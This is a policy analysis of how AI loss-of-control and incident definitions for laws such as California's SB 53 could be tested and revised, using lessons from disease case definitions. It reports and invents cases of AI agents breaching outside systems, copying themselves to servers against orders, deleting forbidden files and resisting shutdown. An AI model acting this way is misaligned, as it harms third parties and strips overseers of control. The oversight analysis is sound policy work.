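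RAND, a research organization, has run many games about more extreme events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games in which researchers and current and former officials played the US president's national security team. The game began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. Much of the discussion was about who was responsible, because responding as if China had attacked would have ruled out the cooperation with China needed against a rogue AI.

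Such an attack is obviously an emergency, even without an incident definition. But the first half of the game could easily have tested a definition, because the players did not yet know that AI was the cause. The facilitator could have asked whether any company had to report the attack at that point. Because no developer had been identified, the players might have concluded that SB 53 did not require anyone to report it.

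RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes 26 games about loss of control, held between June 2025 and February 2026. RAND used them to identify the decisions, capabilities and plans that a crisis would require. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. Games could help them choose those thresholds if the scenarios began earlier, with a few unusual log entries instead of a disaster.

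AI companies hold exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios. The planning described in the article is for the aftermath of a catastrophe, including how to educate Congress, rather than for deciding whether to report a smaller event. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that the Army's exercise with 14 cybersecurity executives in April 2026 was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defense.

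Gomez and colleagues came closest to testing reporting criteria in their ten-incident exercise, but they classified the incidents themselves. None of these exercises seems to have measured whether independent reviewers would agree on which AI events to report.

### A worked example with five scenarios

A regulator could test a definition cheaply before adopting it. Suppose it plans to define loss of control as an AI system acting outside the limits its developer or operator set, when they can't direct or stop it. It gives five short scenarios to 12 reviewers from companies and government offices. Working alone, the reviewers say whether the system in each scenario exceeded its limits, whether people were unable to direct or stop it, and whether the event was a loss of control. They also underline the words in the definition that decided their answer.

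The scenarios and results in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Outside its limits? | Unable to direct or stop it? | Loss of control? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent copies itself to a rented server against orders. Staff can't shut it down for two days. | 12 yes | 12 yes | 12 yes | 100% |
| 2. A chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Staff correct it within a minute. | 12 no | 12 no | 12 no | 100% |
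| 3. A network failure prevents staff from reaching an agent. It rents 200 extra servers, which nobody had approved or forbidden. | 7 yes, 5 no | 12 yes | 7 yes, 5 no | 58% |
| 4. An agent deletes files it had orders not to touch. Staff tell it to stop at once, but the command takes 40 minutes to work. | 12 yes | 6 yes, 6 no | 6 yes, 6 no | 50% |
| 5. A user runs a downloaded model at home and tells it to attack a school's network, which the developer's license forbids. The user can stop it, but the developer can't. | 12 yes | 4 yes, 8 no | 4 yes, 8 no | 67% |

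Agreement here is the share of reviewers who gave the more common answer, so it can't fall below 50%. The 58% agreement on scenario 3 is lower than the 61% that 12 people would average if they each answered by tossing a coin. Two reviewers picked at random would disagree about this scenario more often than they agreed, and so might two companies facing the same event.

The first two scenarios test whether reviewers understand the task. If the reviewers had disagreed about those, the regulator would have needed to check its instructions for problems before blaming the definition.

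In scenario 3, everyone agreed that staff could not stop the agent, so the unclear word is "limits." Some reviewers thought an agent may do only what someone has approved, and others thought it may do anything nobody has forbidden. The regulator has to choose one meaning and write it down.

The definition also sets no time limit within which people must be able to stop a system, which caused the split in scenario 4. The regulator could set one, such as five minutes. Scenario 5 is a problem because "they" could mean the developer, the operator or both. Changing "they can't" to "neither can" would exclude the case, which the regulator could cover under a separate rule on misuse.

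After rewording the definition, the regulator should test it on new reviewers, because the first group may remember the discussion. It should also add new scenarios, in case the new wording works only for these five. With 12 reviewers, a split of eight to four could easily be due to chance, so the underlined words may be more useful than the percentages.

Reviewers should also say whether each event ought to be reported, regardless of the definition. Haustein and colleagues asked for personal opinions as well as decisions under the rules. Without this question, a clear but badly chosen criterion could get a perfect score. For example, reviewers would probably agree that SB 53's loss-of-control criterion does not cover an escaped model that injures nobody. The regulator would find this gap only by asking them whether the state should know about the escape.

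### The limits of exercises

An exercise tests only the situations its writers thought of. New York's drills in 2015 and 2016 all involved travelers, and in 2026 staff were still much more likely to ask about travel than about birds. The earlier drills could not have revealed this gap, though they may not have caused it. Few people writing AI scenarios in 2025 would have thought of hundreds of agents using an improvised message board while they stole the answers to a test. Regulators can partly correct for this by basing scenarios on real near misses and asking outsiders to write some.

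People may also act differently when nothing is at stake. Haustein and colleagues warn that focal points may have favoured notifying WHO in the survey because it seemed the more acceptable answer. They cite a WHO audit that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information in practice. They suspect the causes were weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic concerns.

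In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of one, and one reason given was "maybe fear of its impact." An AI company worried about its share price could feel the same pressure, which is hard to reproduce in a drill.

Staff may find out about an unannounced drill beforehand, and Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some could have done so in their study. Hospital coordinators also received a one-page handout on avian influenza before the drills, so real performance might be worse than the results suggest.

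There is little evidence that exercises improve performance in real emergencies. The New York drills revealed weaknesses, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the practice helped. An AI regulator could test this by randomly choosing half of the incident teams at large developers to practice on new scenarios every month. Six months later, it could give all the teams the same unannounced case and compare the two groups on how many teams recognized it, how quickly they reported it, and how many false alarms they had raised in the meantime.

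## Who revises a definition, and when

When a drill or a set of scenarios exposes a fault in a definition, someone still needs the authority to correct it and a reason to do so soon. An agency can review the definition on fixed dates. It can also agree in advance to review it after a specific trigger, such as a new laboratory test or a failed drill. Without either kind of review, the agency will probably revise the definition only after a real event shows that it is wrong.

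### How US disease definitions change

Most changes to US disease definitions begin as a position statement, a formal proposal to the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists. The Council's members mostly work for state, local and territorial health departments, so the people who propose a change often have to apply it. A member usually drafts the statement with specialists in the disease and staff from CDC. The statement describes the problem with the current definition, sets out the new criteria and includes a revision history. Other members comment on it, and the Council votes at its annual conference in June, with one vote for each state or territory.

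If CDC adopts the new version for national statistics, it usually takes effect the following January. Each state decides under its own laws what doctors and laboratories have to report, so the vote doesn't bind doctors directly, and some states may adopt a change later than others.

CDC labels every version of a definition with a year and keeps the old versions on its website beside the current one. A researcher who finds a strange jump in the anthrax figures can check whether the wording changed that year.

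Position statements also set separate criteria for what doctors and laboratories should report to the health department and how officials then classify the case. The Council can therefore ask for more reports without counting more cases. AI laws tend to combine the two. California's SB 53 uses a single definition of a critical safety incident for both reporting and classification, so developers have no duty to report an event that officials might want to examine and then reject as an incident.

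### Fixed dates and triggers

The annual vote gives the Council a regular chance to revise a definition, but someone has to propose the change. For common diseases, practical problems prompt these proposals. After laboratories adopted quick tests for *Campylobacter*, the 2015 definition counted a positive quick test as a probable case. Health departments in the states worst affected by Lyme disease could not investigate every positive test, so since 2022 those states have counted cases on laboratory evidence alone.

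People don't run into practical problems with a definition they never use. The Council has held more than 20 annual meetings since 2004 without changing the smallpox definition. That may be the right result, but the unchanged text doesn't show whether anyone checked it. A scheduled review of a definition for a dormant threat should therefore require a decision. An agency could make the definition expire after a few years unless officials vote to keep it and publish their reasons, along with the results of any recent tests.

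Fixed dates suit slow changes, such as the retirement of people who remember the last case. They work less well for AI, where a new model can make a definition obsolete a month after its annual review. An AI regulator could write down a few triggers that would start an early review:

- Independent reviewers agree on fewer than 70% of the test scenarios.
- A drill shows that staff don't ask about something the definition depends on.
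- Officials reject a report under the current wording but think the state should have received it.
- Another government changes its definition of the same kind of event.

The 70% figure is only an example. The regulator should choose the number before it sees the results, because people who wrote a definition may otherwise decide that 60% agreement is good enough.

### COVID-19 and the travel criterion

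In February 2020, CDC's criteria for testing a patient for COVID-19 generally required recent travel to China or contact with a known case. On February 19, a severely ill woman who had neither arrived at UC Davis Medical Center in California. By the hospital's account, its doctors asked for a test, but she did not fit the criteria and did not get one immediately. CDC ordered the test on February 23, and it came back positive on February 26. Hers was the first known US case without a link to travel or another patient.

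CDC changed its criteria the next day. Doctors could now test hospitalized patients with a severe, unexplained respiratory illness even if the patients had no known exposure.

The travel criterion made sense because CDC had few working tests and travelers from China were the most likely patients. But it could not detect local spread, the development that would make it wrong. Evidence of earlier local cases emerged later. In April, Santa Clara County announced that autopsies had found the virus in residents who died at home on February 6 and February 17. The county noted that CDC's criteria at the time had limited testing to people with a known travel history and particular symptoms.

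The failure to suspect the disease had also caused harm before the woman reached UC Davis. She had spent four days at another hospital, where 121 workers were exposed to her and three later tested positive, according to *Transmission of COVID-19 to Health Care Personnel During Exposures to a Hospitalized Patient* (Heinzerling, Stuckey and colleagues, 2020). A faster test at UC Davis could not have prevented those infections, but wider testing criteria might have led the first hospital to test her.

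CDC could act within a day because it had issued the testing criteria itself. A national definition for counting cases took longer. Even with an interim procedure that avoided waiting for the June conference, the Council didn't approve one until April 5, about five weeks after the California diagnosis. It revised the definition in August.

### China's successive definitions

China revised its definition of a COVID-19 case repeatedly as the outbreak grew. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve and transmission parameters in mainland China*, describe seven versions issued between January 15 and March 3. The first was very strict, requiring, among other things, a link to Wuhan, pneumonia that showed on a scan, and symptoms that had not improved after three days of antibiotics. Confirming a case required sequencing the virus's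 genome. Later versions accepted PCR tests, milder illness and more kinds of exposure.

The researchers used a model to estimate how much each change increased the share of infections that officials counted. Moving from the first version to the second raised it by a factor of 7.1, from the second to the fourth by 2.8, and from the fourth to the fifth by 4.2. Together, these changes would have multiplied the official count by about 83 even if the true number of infections had stayed constant.

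The researchers estimate that China would have counted 232,000 cases by February 20, instead of the 55,508 it reported, if it had used the fifth version from the beginning and had enough tests. The uncertainty range is wide, from 161,000 to 359,000. Laboratories were also expanding their testing, so some of the increase that the model attributes to the changes in definition may have come from more testing.

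The fifth version also allowed doctors in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, to diagnose cases from symptoms and chest scans without a positive test. When Hubei added these patients to its total in mid-February, it reported 14,840 new cases in one day, 13,332 of them diagnosed this way. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought the epidemic had surged. The next version, less than a week later, removed the category.

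### Mpox in 2022

The 2022 mpox outbreak caused a different problem, because doctors already had a detailed description of the disease. It was based mainly on patients in Central and West Africa, who typically had a fever followed by a widespread rash. *Monkeypox Virus Infection in Humans across 16 Countries* (Thornhill, Barkati and colleagues, 2022) describes 528 patients diagnosed between April and June. Only 62% had a fever before the rash, and 64% had fewer than ten lesions. In 54 patients, the only skin lesion was a single genital ulcer, which a doctor could easily mistake for another sexually transmitted infection.

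A definition that required a fever would have excluded more than a third of these patients. The World Health Organization's first definition for the outbreak, in May, was looser, requiring an unexplained rash and at least one other sign, such as a fever, a headache or swollen lymph nodes. By late August, WHO accepted an unexplained rash alone, or sores on mucous membranes, including in the mouth or rectum, even without a skin rash.

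CDC's outbreak definition also covered patients who did not match the old description. Under it, doctors could suspect mpox after travel or contact with animals, and also after recent close contact within a social network where the disease was spreading.

Officials could make these changes within about three months because clinics were seeing hundreds of patients and laboratories could confirm the disease with a test that didn't depend on the old definition. This let researchers see which symptoms the definition was missing. However, doctors had suspected mpox in all 528 patients before testing them, so people with even less typical symptoms could still be missing from the figures. AI regulators have no test that is independent of their definition, so they would need to collect events that fall outside it before they could learn much about its errors.

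### What a revision does to the counts

Counts from before and after a change in definition can't be compared directly. When the new Lyme disease definition took effect in 2022, the United States reported 62,551 cases, about 1.7 times the annual average for 2017 to 2019. CDC attributed the increase mainly to the new definition.

The best remedy is to record enough about each event to apply both the old and new definitions. In 1993, the CDC expanded its definition of AIDS to include HIV patients who had a very low count of a certain immune cell or any of several additional illnesses. Reported cases among adults and adolescents rose from about 49,000 in 1992 to about 103,500 in 1993. But the CDC had recorded which criteria each patient met, and only about 48,000 of the 1993 cases met the old definition, slightly fewer than in 1992.

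AI regulators will face the same problem if they widen their criteria. Suppose a state receives one report in 2026 under a strict definition and 18 in 2027 under a looser one. If officials apply the looser definition to 2026 and find 12 incidents, then known incidents rose by 50%, not 1,700%. They can do this only if someone kept records of the 11 events that did not count at the time.

Developers hold most of those records and may delete logs they have no duty to keep. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. The preserved data would help investigators and let officials reclassify old events when a definition changes. A regulator could publish totals under both the old and new definitions for a year or so after a revision.

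Being able to compare totals across years is a reason to change a definition carefully and keep the old version on record, but it is a weak reason to leave a bad definition unchanged. If California's first annual totals exclude nearly all loss-of-control events, keeping later totals comparable with them would have little value.

### Who can change the AI definitions?

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires an annual review of the terms that determine which models and companies the law covers. The review does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk," "loss of control," or "critical safety incident." When Newsom signed the law, his office described the review more broadly, announcing that the Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year (Governor of California, 2025).

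The Department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. The Department could also comment on the incident definition, but the law doesn't require it to. This is unfortunate, because the law's instructions for the review would suit an incident definition well. The Department must consider how simple a definition is to apply and whether people outside the company can verify the result. The deception criterion would probably do badly on both points.

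The review also has to keep "frontier model" focused on models at the leading edge of development. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm. If such a model was below SB 53's computing threshold, a better definition of loss of control would not make its developer report anything.

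California's Office of Emergency Services has one relevant rulemaking power, which is to designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to comply with that standard instead. If the federal government adopted a broader incident definition, California could accept reports under it, but developers could still choose the state's narrower one. The Office therefore can't use this power to require reporting under the broader definition.

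According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the Department's recommendations. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a board that could update which models the law covered. Both powers concerned the scope of the law, so neither would clearly have let officials rewrite the definition of an incident.

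New York gives its officials more flexibility. The RAISE Act puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of the law and lets that office make rules. An agency with that power can usually explain an undefined term, such as "loss of control," or specify what a report must contain, but it usually can't remove a condition written into the statute. New York's office could therefore probably clarify when a developer has lost control of a model, but legislators would have to amend the statute to cover a loss of control that injures nobody.

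The EU can change its guidance more easily than its definition. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on any amendment to the definition of a serious incident in Article 3 of the AI Act. The European Commission can update some other provisions itself, including the computing threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, but not that definition. The Commission must regularly assess its guidance on Article 73, though the Act sets no interval, and the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code of practice where appropriate. As adopted in 2024, the Act schedules an evaluation of the whole law every four years, starting in August 2029. Developers may have released several more generations of models before the first evaluation.

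*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the Commission's non-binding guidance interprets serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches. This guidance has already affected the response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report. A regulator can therefore receive reports of a wider range of events without changing the law, as long as companies cooperate. If a company refuses, a court may have to decide whether the guidance interprets the definition too broadly.

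### California's revision after the breach

California is now revising its definition because of an event. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents, and OpenAI asked the state on August 21 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty covered only conduct that could both bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

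That wording would probably cover the last incident, the Hugging Face breach, in which agents downloaded private code. But it describes that breach more closely than the general danger, and it leaves some large gaps. An agent that escaped its test environment but stayed within its developer's systems would not count, since no outside party was involved. Neither would an agent that took over another company's servers to run copies of itself, if it could not reach confidential information there.

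A common risk of revising a definition after an event is that the new version covers only similar events. CDC's wider COVID-19 criteria reduced this risk by covering any severe respiratory illness without another explanation, including cases unlike the California patient's. An equivalent AI criterion would cover serious unauthorized actions that the developer can't explain, whichever system they affect.

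OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session, and no amendment passed. Newsom's September order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes. CalMatters reports that Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special session.

Meanwhile, more cases came to light. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so through a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google took almost two months to tell the public. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout had clearly met the definition used in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

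The state's response was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by the Government Operations Agency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to November 16 and says the agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. The report recommends extending disclosure rules to loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports.

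Like the 72-hour limit in SB 1047, the 48-hour deadline would have made little difference to how soon OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. It could have mattered a great deal for the Australian breach, if the definition had covered it. But a shorter deadline makes a vague definition harder to use. A developer can establish in two days that its agent entered another company's servers, but it would struggle to decide in that time whether a model's deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. If legislators shorten the deadline without simplifying the criteria, companies may send more incomplete reports or wait longer before deciding that they have "discovered" an incident.

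The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. California could then be using "loss of control" as a criterion for both reporting and shutdown. A mistaken shutdown could interrupt a service that millions of people use, which is far more disruptive than the staff time taken up by a mistaken report. As with the pre-event and post-event definitions of smallpox, one wording is unlikely to suit both purposes. The shutdown criterion should require stronger evidence than the reporting criterion, which can be loose.

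One part of the proposal resembles a review trigger. After each shutdown order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Shutdowns should be very rare, so a review that depends on them might never happen. Legislators could extend the requirement to the incident definition and start the review after any serious event that the definition left out, without waiting for a shutdown.

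None of these recommendations is law. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, notes that the legislature returns on December 7, 2026, so there was no bill to examine in early December. The political conditions are favorable because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting," and the speaker of the Assembly has said AI safety rules will be a top priority.

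Even so, the change could take a long time. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Legislators can make an urgent law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. Wiblin reports that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could do this if they largely agree. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their own laws, or companies would face different definitions in different states.

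### Should an agency or the legislature decide?

Speed is the main argument for letting an agency update a definition. CDC corrected its COVID-19 testing criteria in a day, whereas California may need more than a year to update a definition. A regulator could also make small corrections that legislators would never find time for, such as specifying how quickly a developer must be able to stop a model.

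*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, contains a less obvious argument for flexibility. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. But an incident definition that excludes the most informative events generates little of that evidence. The breakouts that led to California's proposals became public mainly because companies, victims and outside researchers disclosed them. If legislators will widen the definition only after seeing evidence, a narrow definition can delay that change by limiting the evidence the state collects.

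Unlike the Council's disease definitions, which mainly determine how health departments count cases, an AI incident definition determines when a company has broken the law. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to report. Companies need to know their duties in advance, and they may have to build new monitoring before they can comply. Frequent changes to the definition would make compliance harder and could lead staff to apply an outdated version.

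Fixing the definition in statute also makes elected officials responsible for it. They hold public hearings, and voters can see who supported a change. An agency may face pressure from the governor or the companies it regulates, and it could quietly narrow a definition as easily as widen it. But legislators can be pressured too. California legislators removed several broader incident criteria in 2025 to answer opponents of SB 53, which is a large part of why the definition needs revision now.

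Delegation also requires an agency that knows the subject. The Office of Emergency Services had never handled an AI incident report when it assessed the Hugging Face breach, and at the August hearing nobody mentioned the criterion most likely to apply. The Council works partly because its voting members use disease definitions in their jobs. California would need a similar group, such as one made up of incident investigators, independent evaluators and security staff from organizations that AI agents have attacked. Company staff should be able to comment because they know what their logs can show, but they shouldn't control the vote.

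A reasonable compromise would keep the definition's purpose and minimum scope in statute and let the agency add temporary criteria. For example, the Office could require reports of a newly discovered kind of breakout for one year, after a short public consultation. The new criterion would then expire unless legislators approved it. During the first few months, a company that misread it in good faith could correct its mistake without penalty.

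Removing a criterion should take longer than adding one, because a mistaken removal is harder to notice. The agency will notice if a new criterion is too loose because it will receive useless reports, but when it removes a useful criterion, the reports stop arriving, which could look like an improvement in safety. Before removing a criterion, the agency should publish the reports filed under it, without naming the companies, and ask independent reviewers which ones the state could safely have missed.
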